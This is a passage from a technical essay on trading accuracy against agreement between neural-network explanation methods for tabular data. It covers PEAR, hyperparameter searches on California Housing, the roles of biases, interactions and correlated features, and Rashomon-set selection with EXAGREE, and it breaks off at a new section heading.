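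The case for XGBoost has weakened since 2023. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree-based models beat networks on medium-sized tables. But in one of the rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), a tuned plain network called RealMLP has an Elo rating of 1,146, against 1,090 for tuned XGBoost and 918 for a tuned linear model. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, RealMLP would beat XGBoost about 58% of the time and lose to the linear model about one time in five.

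The leading models are now mostly tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on many tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that such a model beat tuned versions of XGBoost and other methods in a single forward pass, without training on the new table. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, are all either tabular foundation models or systems that automatically combine and tune models.

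Accuracy is therefore no longer a reason to avoid neural networks for tabular data, but PEAR as it stands cannot be applied to the best ones. PEAR adds its consensus loss while a network trains on the developer's own data, and a foundation model used in its default form has no such training step. A developer would have to fine-tune the model on each table, or its makers would have to include the consensus loss in pretraining.

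## Tuning hyperparameters for accuracy and agreement together

A developer can also raise agreement without changing the training loss by tuning hyperparameters such as layer width. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein trained networks only to predict the median house value in Californian districts, and searched for hyperparameters that gave both low error and high agreement.

Unlike PEAR, a hyperparameter search needs only a score for each trained network, so it can use explainers such as KernelSHAP. However, every score requires at least one complete training run.

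### The search loop

Each network had four hidden layers. The second and third were half as wide as the first, and the fourth was a quarter as wide. The search covered seven settings:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Units in the first hidden layer | 4 to 1,024, in powers of two |
| Passes through the training data (epochs) | 16 to 2,048, in powers of two |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024, in powers of two |
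| Dropout probability | 0 to 0.4 |
| Learning-rate multiplier | 0.1 to 5 |
| Activation function | ReLU, LeakyReLU, ELU or Swish |
| Optimiser | Adam, Adamax, NAdam, RAdam, SGD, Adagrad or RMSprop |

Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. The learning-rate multiplier makes each weight update larger or smaller than the optimiser's usual size. Even without these two settings there are 14,112 combinations, far too many to train, so the search used a loop:

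1. Choose 20 initial configurations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them evenly over the range of each setting.
2. Train each configuration twice, score both networks on the validation data and average the scores.
3. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts the score of an untried configuration without training it. The surrogate here was Kriging, which bases its prediction on the scores of similar configurations.
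4. Search the surrogate for the most promising configuration, using an algorithm called differential evolution that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates.
5. Train and score that configuration, add the result to the data, and return to step 3.

The budget was 60 evaluations after the initial 20 configurations. If each of the two training runs counts as an evaluation, the surrogate chose only 30 new configurations, which is few for seven settings.

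### What each search optimised

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein ran the search three times with different objectives. The error-only search minimised the mean squared error, with prices measured in units of $100,000.

The weighted search gave error and agreement equal weight, which amounts to minimising

mean squared error − mean Spearman correlation

The correlation is between Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP, after averaging each explainer's attributions over the dataset. Weighting error and correlation equally favours agreement heavily here. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 would offset an increase in squared error from 0.27 to almost 0.67. Linear regression has an error of only about 0.53 on this dataset, so tuning with this objective could select a network that predicts worse than a linear model.

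The desirability search converted each measure to a score between 0 and 1. An error of 0.1 or less scored 1, and an error of 0.7 or more scored 0. A correlation of 1 scored 1, and a correlation of 0.5 or less scored 0. Scores changed linearly in between. With the geometric mean as the total, a network with an error of 0.267 and a correlation of 0.984 gets

√[(0.7 − 0.267)/0.6 × (0.984 − 0.5)/0.5] = √(0.72 × 0.97) = 0.84

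Schwarzschild and colleagues accept a loss of accuracy only if the network still beats a linear model. By that standard, the limit on error is too lenient and would need to be near 0.53. The limit on correlation is strict, since a network with excellent predictions but a correlation of 0.45 scores zero.

### A scan of 100 configurations

Before comparing the searches, Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein trained 100 configurations spread across the search space and plotted their error against their agreement, leaving out six with errors above 3. The network with the lowest error, about 0.2, had a correlation of only about 0.35, but others reached correlations above 0.95 without much more error. With error on the horizontal axis, the Pareto front was almost vertical, so small differences in error among the accurate networks went with very large differences in agreement.

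The researchers describe three regions in the space of configurations. Networks in the first region predict poorly and have comparatively low agreement. Those in the second predict very well but also have low agreement. The third is a trade-off region between the other two, where agreement is high and the error is still reasonable.

The scan does not fit this description well. Every configuration with an error above 0.5 had a correlation of at least 0.75, and the researchers note that the corner of the plot for high error and very low agreement is empty. A correlation of 0.75 is low compared with 0.98, but it is more than twice that of the most accurate network. The researchers base the three regions on plots of the two searches for agreement, which include errors up to 10, so those searches may have found some poor networks with low agreement. In the scan, though, only the more accurate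 networks had low agreement, and some accurate networks had high agreement, so explanations seem able to disagree when error is low but don't always do so.

### Results on validation and test data

The three searches chose networks with the following results. Lower is better for error, and higher is better for agreement.

| | Error-only | Weighted | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, validation | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
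| Error, test | 0.266 | 0.359 | 0.346 |
| Agreement, validation | 0.524 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Agreement, test | 0.826 | 1.0 | 0.984 |

On the validation data, agreement appears to require almost no loss of accuracy. The weighted network's error is 6% higher than the error-only network's, and the desirability network is better on both measures.

On the test data, none of the three networks dominates another, so there is a trade-off that was absent from the validation data. The desirability network's squared error is 30% higher than the error-only network's, and the weighted network's is 35% higher. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) rises from about $52,000 to between $59,000 and $60,000. The gain in agreement is also smaller than on the validation data, because the error-only network's correlation is 0.826 rather than 0.524.

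The test figures are the better guide to how much accuracy is lost for high agreement, because the searches used the validation data to choose the networks. But these figures come from one network per objective, and the error-only network was a weak baseline. The desirability search tried a configuration with a lower validation error than the 0.267 of its final choice, so it beat the error-only search at minimising error, even though that was only half of its objective. The scan, which used no optimiser, reached about 0.2. Luck may explain part of this, since 0.2 is the lowest of 100 noisy measurements. But if a better search could reliably reach 0.2, high agreement would reduce accuracy by more than the comparison with the error-only network suggests.

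### Why the error rose on the test data

One likely cause of the gap between validation and test error is selection. In both searches for agreement, the configurations with the highest correlations clustered around a validation error of 0.4. The chosen networks had validation errors of 0.286 and 0.267, which are unusually low for networks with such high agreement. These low errors were probably partly luck, since the networks' test errors of 0.359 and 0.346 are closer to 0.4 than to their validation errors.

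*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that this problem is usually mild but occasionally severe across hyperparameter searches in general. In about 10% of cases, the chosen configuration generalised worse than the default or the first one tried. An increase in error of 26% to 30% between validation and test data would be a fairly severe case. However, selection is not the whole explanation, because the error-only search also picked its best score and its error did not rise.

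A few extreme districts could also be responsible. One district in the dataset has a recorded average of more than 1,200 occupants per household, and a network can make absurd predictions for such an input. The test set has about 4,100 districts, so a single prediction that was wrong by $1.8 million would add 0.08 to the mean squared error, which is the whole difference between the desirability network's validation and test errors. Reporting the median error as well would show whether the networks had become worse in general or had failed on a handful of districts.

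Karl and colleagues warn that an estimate from a single train-test split can have high variance, and they recommend repeating the procedure over several splits. Running a new search on each of five splits could show whether the 30% increase was typical. This would take five times as much computing, but the networks are small.

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that networks in the trade-off region may generalise better, because consistent attributions could be a sign of simpler and more stable use of the features. Their own results are weak evidence against this, since the error of both high-agreement networks rose on new data while that of the error-only network stayed the same. The test districts came from the same dataset, so these results are little guide to how the networks would perform in a different housing market.

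### The unstable agreement score

The error-only network's correlation rose from 0.524 on the validation data to 0.826 on the test data. Changing the sample of districts was enough to cause this difference, even though each sample had about 4,100 districts. The correlation is most likely this sensitive because positive and negative attributions cancel when they are averaged before the comparison.

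The correlation of 0.35 for the most accurate network in the scan could be just as unstable. If another sample could have given 0.65, the front is steep partly because of noise in the agreement score. The two networks tuned for agreement were much steadier, scoring 0.984 or more on both samples. This suggests their high agreement was real, at least for the averaged attributions. These scores do not distinguish the two networks from each other, because 0.984 and 1.0 differ by one swap of neighbouring features in one explainer's ranking.

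The metric may not reflect disagreement about the direction of a feature's effect. For the error-only network, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP gave latitude a strong positive effect on price in the validation data, while DeepLIFT gave it a strong negative one. A user would probably consider this the most serious disagreement. But if the correlation ranks features by absolute score, all three explainers could still rank latitude near the top, and the conflict would hardly lower the correlation.

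### Training length and the other chosen settings

All three searches chose the Swish activation function and a batch size of 128, but the other settings varied:

| | Error-only | Weighted | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the first hidden layer | 256 | 1,024 | 32 |
| Approximate number of weights | 60,000 | 928,000 | 1,200 |
| Learning-rate multiplier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.67 |
| Epochs | 512 | 64 | 128 |
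| Dropout probability | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Optimiser | RMSprop | Adamax | Adamax |

The two networks with high agreement are at opposite extremes of size, one with roughly 750 times as many weights as the other. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein conclude that agreement is not clearly related to network size. Two networks are too few to establish this in general, but they show that a network need not be small to have high agreement.

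Training length is a more plausible explanation. The error-only network trained for four to eight times as many epochs as the other two. A network usually learns broad patterns before fine detail, so stopping early could leave it with a higher error and a simpler function on which explainers agree more. If so, the number of epochs alone might produce most of the trade-off. The change of optimiser could also have contributed, since both high-agreement networks used Adamax. Each objective was searched only once, so the choices these two networks share could also be a coincidence.

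A small experiment would distinguish between these explanations. One could train the error-only configuration for 64, 128, 256 and 512 epochs, with several random seeds for each length, and measure error and agreement after each run. If agreement fell steadily with more training, a developer could control it by choosing when to stop.

The chosen width of 1,024 is the largest the search allowed, and the chosen learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 is the smallest. Better configurations may lie outside these limits.

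### Comparison with PEAR on California Housing

PEAR and the tuning study used versions of the same housing data, but most other details differ:

| | PEAR | Tuning study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify prices as high or low | Predict the price |
| Features | 7 | 8 |
| What changes | The training loss | Seven hyperparameters |
| Explainers compared | 6 | 3 |
| How agreement is measured | On each input, then averaged | On attributions averaged over the dataset |
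| Cost on test data | 11% more mistakes (λ = 0.5) | 30% to 35% higher squared error |
| Share of the lead over a linear model lost | 51% (λ = 0.5) | About a third |
| Training runs behind the result | Several for each λ | One search for each objective |

The losses in accuracy look more alike when squared error is converted to typical error. A squared error 30% to 35% higher means a typical error 14% to 16% larger, which is not far from PEAR's 11% more mistakes. But the two percentages still measure different things, because a larger price error changes a classification only if it moves the prediction across the boundary between high and low. The shares of the lead are slightly easier to compare because both are measured against a linear model. The tuning study's share is rough, though, because it relies on a figure of about 0.53 for linear regression from outside the study.

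The tuning study's agreement metric is easier to satisfy than PEAR's, so a network with a correlation of 0.984 by the tuning study's metric might score poorly by PEAR's. These shares therefore don't show that tuning sacrifices less accuracy.

PEAR gives clearer evidence than the tuning study about what causes the drop in accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the architecture, optimiser and batch size fixed and changed mainly λ, although the number of epochs also differed. In the tuning study, up to five settings changed at once. However, the tuning study had the advantage of exploring many architectures, and it found networks with high agreement that were trained only for prediction. Better ordinary settings may therefore provide some of the agreement that PEAR gains through its consensus loss.

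Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks without the consensus loss but with up to a thousand times more weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. On California Housing, accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.4%, but agreement barely improved on any of their metrics.

The two methods would be simple to compare directly. A developer could measure the networks from both on the same test districts, with the same explainers and metric, and sort the predicted prices into high and low. The developer could also add λ to the hyperparameters, so that one search covered both methods.

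### Other research on tuning and explanations

Before the 2025 study, researchers had searched for architectures that were both accurate and interpretable. *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search* (2021) balances accuracy against "introspectability", a measure of how easy a network's internal workings are to inspect. The most accurate networks had more convolutional layers, and the most introspectable ones had more pooling layers, which condense information. Introspectable networks also had fewer weights and a lower generalisation error. This is some evidence that interpretable networks generalise better, but a network could be introspectable without agreement between explainers, or the reverse.

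No later study appears to have used agreement between explainers as a tuning objective. The closest recent work examines how tuning affects the output of a single explainer. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) trains models repeatedly on patient data and compares their average attributions over 200 patients near the decision boundary. As its title suggests, attributions for equally accurate models can highlight different genes, depending on which hyperparameters the developer tried. This would be a problem even for a developer who tuned for agreement, because explainers could agree perfectly on each of two configurations but list different important features for each one.

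The gene study uses both SHAP and LIME but never compares their scores. SHAP explains the model's score before its conversion to a probability, while LIME explains the probability itself. A search that rewarded agreement between them would partly favor models for which this difference happens not to matter. The tuning study avoids this problem because its networks predict a price, not a probability.

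## What agreement demands of the learned function

The accuracy losses in these experiments may occur because agreement pushes a network towards a linear function, which has the same slopes everywhere. A network beats a linear model only because its slopes can change between inputs. If agreement required constant slopes, more agreement would bring the network's accuracy down towards the linear model's.

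There is some truth in this, but a linear function does not guarantee agreement, and some curved functions allow it.

### Tests for linearity

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether PEAR makes networks more linear. They plotted the network's raw score for one class across the plane through three random test examples in input space. A linear function has straight, parallel, evenly spaced contour lines. The contours often looked more like this at λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.95 than at λ = 0.

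They also measured the effect on the Electricity dataset. They fitted a linear regression to the network's scores on each of ten random planes and computed the mean absolute error of the fit. The error fell as λ rose, so training for agreement does seem to make a network more linear.

Making the networks more linear was not enough to make their explanations agree. In networks trained with stronger weight decay instead of the consensus loss, the error of the linear fit fell by a similar amount, but agreement barely improved. At the strongest weight decay, accuracy on Electricity dropped from 81.3% to 76.9%, nearly twice the drop at λ = 0.75. Accuracy on the other two datasets fell by half a point or less.

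However, the error of the linear fit depends on the size of the scores as well as their shape. Halving all of a network's scores halves the error but leaves the contours just as curved. Weight decay tends to shrink the scores by shrinking the weights, so these networks may have been less linear than the error suggests. Dividing the error by the spread of the scores on each plane would correct for this. Integrated Gradients also depends on the slopes along the line from the reference input to the test example, but the planes pass through test examples and usually miss the reference input.

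### Whether PEAR multiplies by the input

The link between linearity and agreement depends on whether PEAR's code includes the last step of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by each feature's distance from its reference value. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave this unclear. If the code omits that step, a linear network has a consensus loss of zero, because its slope at the input equals its average slope.

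Another of their experiments suggests that the code does not multiply. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, and counted how often each explainer put at least one random feature in its top five. The results for ordinarily trained networks, in percent, were:

| | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 1.1 | 0.0 | 43.2 |
| California Housing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
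| Electricity | 4.0 | 0.9 | 15.8 |

Multiplying by the input gives a low score to any important feature whose value is near zero, and a random feature can take its place in the top five. This clearly happened with Gradient × Input but not with Integrated Gradients, so the version of Integrated Gradients in PEAR was probably the average slope alone. Schwarzschild and colleagues' published code could confirm or refute this.

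If this is right, the objection that a linear network can have a large consensus loss applies to standard Integrated Gradients but not to PEAR as its developers ran it. The weight decay result would also be harder to explain by linearity alone. Gradient and the average slope agree perfectly on a linear network, so networks whose agreement barely improved must have remained clearly nonlinear along the lines from the reference input.

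### Disagreement about a linear function

Gradient and Gradient × Input can disagree even for a linear function. For f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.5, 3), Gradient gives (2, 1) and Gradient × Input gives (1, 3), so they rank the two features in opposite orders.

Koenen and Wright point out that Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give a third answer for a linear model. Each feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from its average. If x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 3, the scores are (1, 0), because x₂ equals its average here. Standardising the features makes every average zero, and then SHAP matches Gradient × Input, but Gradient still differs from both.

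Training can make Gradient and Gradient × Input agree here only by changing the coefficients. Write the function as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights positive. At (0.5, 3), Gradient ranks x₁ first if w₁ > w₂, and Gradient × Input ranks it first if 0.5w₁ > 3w₂, or w₁ > 6w₂. The rankings therefore match if

w₁ < w₂ or w₁ > 6w₂

At the mirrored input (3, 0.5), they match if

w₁ > w₂ or w₁ < w₂/6

To satisfy both conditions, one weight must be more than six times the other. If a ratio of two fits the data best, the model has to underweight a useful feature or overweight the other, and either change makes its predictions worse. The function is linear throughout, so curvature does not cause this loss of accuracy.

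### Agreement about a curved function

Some curved functions have slopes that stay constant along every line from the reference input. One example is a network of ReLU units with no bias terms. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without biases, multiplying all the input features by a positive number α multiplies every sum in the network by α, and so also the output:

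f(αx) = αf(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

α × (slope at αx) = α × (slope at x)

The slopes at αx and x are therefore equal. As α goes from 0 to 1, the points αx trace the line from an all-zero reference input to x, so the average slope along that line is the slope at x. Multiplying by xᵢ shows that Integrated Gradients equals Gradient × Input.

The function |x₁ − x₂| is a network of this kind, because it equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 3) its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are −1 and 1, and they stay the same along the straight line back to zero. At (3, 1) the signs are reversed. No line from zero crosses the sharp bend where x₁ = x₂.

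Biases let the network's function bend partway along the line from the zero baseline to the input. Consider 2 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.8) + x₂ at the input (1, 1). The slope for x₁ is 2 at the input but zero for the first 80% of the line, so it averages 0.4. Gradient × Input gives (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (0.4, 1), so they rank the two features in opposite orders. Without the bias of −0.8, the two explainers would agree, but the network could no longer represent the threshold at 0.8.

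Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved this equality and a more general result in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for some k of at least 1, Integrated Gradients equals Gradient × Input divided by k. The product x₁ · x₂ has k = 2, so its Integrated Gradients scores are half its Gradient × Input scores. Dividing every score by the same number does not change their ranking.

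Removing biases doesn't make all explainers agree. For |x₁ − x₂| at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (−1, 3), but SHAP with the same reference gives (0, 2). SHAP gives x₁ zero because it averages two cases: revealing x₁ first raises the output by 1, and revealing it second lowers it by 1. The equality also requires a suitable activation function. ReLU and LeakyReLU qualify, but Swish, which all three searches selected in the tuning study on house prices, does not.

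If PEAR's Integrated Gradients computes only the average slope, any ReLU network without biases has a consensus loss of zero, however sharply it bends. Training could therefore lower the loss by weakening the biases instead of straightening the function. Training probably did more than weaken the biases in the PEAR experiments, because agreement between LIME and SHAP also rose. Comparing the biases at λ = 0 and λ = 0.75 would show how much weakening them contributed.

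### What removing biases costs

Hesse and colleagues wanted a faster way to compute Integrated Gradients during training, but their experiments also give direct evidence on accuracy and agreement. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, with and without biases, and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. They also measured the average relative difference between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. All figures are percentages.

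| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with biases | 79.21 | 90.44 | 92.56 |
| Accuracy without biases | 78.54 | 90.25 | 91.12 |
| Difference between explainers, with biases | 79.0 | 97.8 | 93.8 |
| Difference between explainers, without biases | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The disagreement between these two explainers almost vanished, and the small remainder comes from approximating the integral. Top-5 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues call this loss marginal, which is fair for AlexNet and VGG16, but ResNet-50 made 19% more errors. Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure, so the loss could be larger when only the top guess counts.

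They also found almost no loss on a medical table, where the task was to predict from 118 yes-or-no attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later. They trained on 200 random samples of 100 people each. The result is weak evidence for larger tables, because a network can learn little fine structure from 100 examples, with or without biases.

Images are probably a favourable case. Without biases, multiplying an input by α multiplies all the class scores by α, so the predicted class stays the same. Multiplying an image by α changes only its contrast, and a low-contrast photograph of a dog still shows a dog. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the test images, the AlexNet without biases kept its accuracy, while the ordinary AlexNet became much less accurate.

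In a table with standardised features, the same property forces the network to predict the same class for a customer who is slightly above average on every feature and one who is far above average on all of them. A customer who is average on every feature gets a score of zero for every class. Suppose there is only one feature, and the correct class depends on whether its value is more than one standard deviation from the average. A network without biases must predict one class for all positive values and one class for all negative values. If the classes are equally common and the values are spread symmetrically, it is right only half the time. Hesse and colleagues advise developers to check how their network performs without biases before relying on this method.

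### Interactions between features

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Herbinger and colleagues analyse how this causes disagreement, using the function

f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₁ varies around zero and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the effect of x₁ depends on how an explainer measures it:

| Way of measuring the effect of x₁ | Score |
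|---|---|
| Reveal x₁ when the other features are unknown | 0 |
| Average over all orderings, as SHAP does | 1.5 |
| Remove x₁ when the other features are known | 3 |

The score in the top row is zero because the effect is 3 when x₂ is 1 and −3 when x₂ is −1, and these cancel out. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if explainers treat absent features the same way, any difference between these kinds of score is a weighted sum of the model's interactions, so the scores agree if the model has no interactions.

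A network can therefore remove this disagreement by dropping the product 3x₁x₂, but that may lose a lot of accuracy. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 1, x₃ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₄ equals x₃ plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The output then has a variance of 22. The product contributes 9 of this, none of which can be captured by adding separate effects of x₁ and x₂. If the true outcome follows this function exactly, a model without the interaction explains at most 13/22, or about 59%, of the variance.

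Real data contain similar patterns. Herbinger and colleagues trained models to predict hourly rentals in a bike-sharing scheme. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Whether it was a working day affected the predictions only through interactions with other features, mainly the hour. A network that dropped these interactions would have to predict the same daily pattern for a Tuesday and a Sunday. Herbinger and colleagues avoid this loss by explaining each region separately. For a neural network, three rounds of splitting, which produce up to eight regions, reduced the disagreement due to interactions to 3% of what it had been.

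PEAR's consensus loss does not penalise every interaction. If it uses the average slope without multiplying by the input, the product x₁ · x₂ on its own incurs no penalty, because its average slopes are exactly half its slopes at the input. Combining the product with linear terms introduces a penalty. For the four-feature function at (1, 1, 1, 1), the slopes are (3, 3, 1, 2) and the average slopes from zero are (1.5, 1.5, 1, 2). x₄ moves from third place to first, and the Pearson correlation is only 0.43. The network could raise the correlation by weakening either the product or the linear terms, but either change would make the predictions worse.

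### Correlated features

Correlated features can cause disagreement even without interactions, because explainers handle absent features differently. Marginal SHAP fills them in from the data as a whole, while conditional SHAP uses examples that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree in general only if the features are independent.

In the four-feature example, x₃ and x₄ are correlated but enter the function as a simple sum, x₃ + 2x₄. Suppose that both equal 1. Marginal SHAP gives them scores of 1 and 2. Under conditional SHAP, knowing only x₃ raises the expected output by 3, because x₄ then averages 1. Knowing only x₄ raises it by about 2.76, with 2 from x₄ itself and 0.76 from what it reveals about x₃. Knowing both raises it by 3. Averaging over the two orderings gives

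x₃: (3 + 0.24)/2 = 1.62

x₄: (2.76 + 0)/2 = 1.38

The ranking reverses even though this part of the function is linear. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this kind of disagreement comes entirely from the difference between the marginal and conditional distributions.

Training can change how the model uses the features, but not the correlation in the data. If the network replaced x₃ + 2x₄ with 3x₃, both versions of SHAP would rank x₃ above x₄, but the network would lose the part of x₄ that x₃ does not predict, which accounts for 4/22, or 18%, of the variance in the output. If x₄ were an exact copy of x₃, the replacement would lose no accuracy, but the two versions would still differ in whether they give the unused copy any credit.

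Correlation between features can also let a network gain some agreement without losing accuracy. If two features are always equal in the data, an input such as (1, 0) never occurs, but marginal SHAP may still evaluate the network there. Sarpong and Commey warn that a model's output on such inputs is extrapolation. These outputs don't affect test accuracy, so a consensus loss could change them to increase agreement without making the network's predictions on real data worse.

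### When to expect a loss of accuracy

Each pair of explainers is sensitive to different properties of a function:

| Pair of explainers | What can make their rankings differ |
|---|---|
| Gradient and the average slope from the reference input | Slopes that change along that line by different proportions |
| Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, zero reference | The same |
| Gradient and Gradient × Input | Different feature values, even if the function is linear |
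| Integrated Gradients and SHAP, same reference | Interactions |
| Marginal and conditional SHAP | Correlated features, even if the function is linear |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree exactly on any function that is a sum of separate effects of each feature, even if those effects are nonlinear. For 2 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.8) + x₂ at (1, 1), both give (0.4, 1), while Gradient gives (2, 1). If the data follow this function, a network can fit them perfectly while Integrated Gradients and SHAP still agree. Making Gradient agree as well would require weakening the threshold, which would make the predictions less accurate.

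Requiring agreement should therefore reduce accuracy when accurate predictions depend on structure that the chosen explainers summarise differently. The loss should be small when the explainers treat that structure alike, or when the disagreement comes from inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey are right that changing the explainers can remove a disagreement that would otherwise require a less accurate model. But their claim that disagreement between explainers with different assumptions "reflects the choices, not the model" is too strong, because the same two explainers can agree fully on one function and disagree on another.

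Before training for agreement, a developer can roughly estimate the likely loss of accuracy by fitting a linear model, an additive model that allows curved effects but no interactions, and an ordinary network. If the additive model is as accurate as the network, agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP should be possible with little loss. If the network is much more accurate, its advantage probably depends on interactions, and a larger loss is likely. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared their networks with linear models and XGBoost but not with an additive model, so it is unclear whether the networks lost the largest share of their lead on California Housing because of interactions, thresholds, or less stable training on that dataset.

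## Raising agreement while holding accuracy fixed

Networks may be able to reach the same agreement while losing less accuracy than they did in the PEAR experiments. Many different networks can predict almost equally well on the same data, and explainers may agree much more about some of them than about others. If so, a developer could choose one of the networks with high agreement and lose almost no accuracy.

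### The Rashomon set

Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the prediction loss of a model f, and f* is the best model, the set with margin ε is

R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(f*)}

If the best loss is 0.40 and ε is 0.05, the set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.42. Some researchers use L(f*) + ε as the limit, which would allow losses of up to 0.45 here.

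Choosing the model with the most agreement inside this set caps the increase in loss by construction, but the set may not contain a model with high agreement. For example, suppose the outcome is 2x₁ + x₂ plus random noise, and the features are independent with a variance of 1. Gradient and Gradient × Input rank the two features in the same order at both (0.5, 3) and (3, 0.5) only if one weight is more than six times the other. The most accurate weights that meet this condition are about 2.11 and 0.35, which increase the mean squared error by about 0.43. If the noise has a variance of 1, the best possible error is 1 and a 5% margin allows an increase of only 0.05, so no linear model in the set gives agreement at both inputs. If the noise has a variance of 9, the margin allows an increase of 0.45, so the set does contain such a model.

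Even in the noisy case, raising agreement reduces accuracy. The best model lowers the squared error from 14 to 9, while the high-agreement model lowers it to 9.43, losing about 9% of the improvement. A model can therefore stay within 5% of the lowest error and still lose a larger share of the improvement.

Müller and colleagues counted all networks within 5% of the best accuracy as equally good. On California Housing, the ordinary network in the PEAR study led logistic regression by only 3.3 points, so a five-point margin would count the linear model and every PEAR network on that dataset as good as the ordinary network. Any loss of accuracy from raising agreement would then be ignored. A small share of the lead over a linear model would be a more useful margin.

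Nobody can check every model in a typical Rashomon set. Ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*). In practice, researchers start from one trained reference model and sample others near it. If the reference model is weak, the limit on the sampled models' loss is looser.

### Searching for a preferred ranking with EXAGREE

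*EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches a Rashomon set for a model whose explanation matches the feature ranking that a stakeholder, such as a doctor, prefers. It therefore optimises agreement between an explainer and a person's ranking, not agreement between explainers.

The search has five steps:

1. Put a mask in front of the reference model. The mask has one number per feature and changes the inputs before they reach the model. Sample many masks, and keep those for which the loss stays within the margin.
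2. Compute a feature attribution for each masked model by permutation importance, which is the increase in loss when random values replace a feature's real ones. This gives one ranking for the whole dataset.
3. Train a small network to predict these attributions from the mask, so that the program can calculate how a change in the mask would affect them.
4. Turn the predicted attributions into soft ranks, and adjust 50 masks in parallel to raise the Spearman correlation with the target ranking. Update only masks that stay within the margin.
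5. Compute the real attributions of the resulting models, because the predicted ones are approximate.

Li and colleagues tested this on six datasets with ε = 0.05. They used the order of the weights in a logistic regression as a stand-in for the stakeholder's ranking. The table gives each explanation's Spearman correlation with that order.

| Dataset | Original network, SHAP | Original network, permutation importance | Selected model, permutation importance |
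|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | −0.04 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| German Credit | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| HELOC (home loans) | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Li and colleagues report gains of up to 0.43 for the networks, but they compare the selected model with the average of several baselines, one of which is a random ranking. With the same explainer before and after selection, the largest gain is 0.19. The gains on Adult, Gaussian and HELOC are no larger than the margins of error. On German Credit, the selected model still differs greatly from the target, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' proof that a matching model may not exist. If one feature matters more than another in every model in the set, selecting a different model cannot reverse their order.

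The claim that accuracy does not suffer rests on the 5% limit, but that limit applies to log loss (cross-entropy), and accuracy can change by a different amount. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.505 to 0.495, the loss on that example rises by only 3%, but a correct prediction becomes a mistake. A model with many borderline cases could therefore lose noticeable accuracy within the limit. Li and colleagues also tried margins of 10% and 20% on the synthetic data, and larger margins generally gave better matches. So there is still a trade-off, which ε controls as λ does in PEAR.

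The masks probably also restrict the search. If they only rescale features, a reference model that computes x₁ · x₂ can become 2x₁ · x₂ but never |x₁ − x₂|. Li and colleagues' assumption that every model in the set can be represented by some mask therefore seems too strong.

Matching a target can make explainers agree indirectly, but only if several of them match it closely. If two rankings have Spearman correlations a and b with the same target, their correlation with each other must lie between

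ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two explainers each have a correlation of 0.9 with the same reference ranking, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. At 0.7, that minimum falls to −0.02, so they may not agree at all. On COMPAS, SHAP scored −0.04 and permutation importance 0.86, so their rankings of the original network's features had a correlation of at most 0.48. The main results explain the selected model only with permutation importance, so they don't show whether SHAP agreed more closely with permutation importance on that model.

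A developer could adapt the method by replacing the stakeholder's ranking with a second explainer's ranking of the same model. The search would then maximise explanation agreement under a cap on the loss. This change would also avoid a weakness of fixed targets. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how a fixed target favours the same explanation for two models even when they give the features different relative weights.

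### How much near-equal models differ

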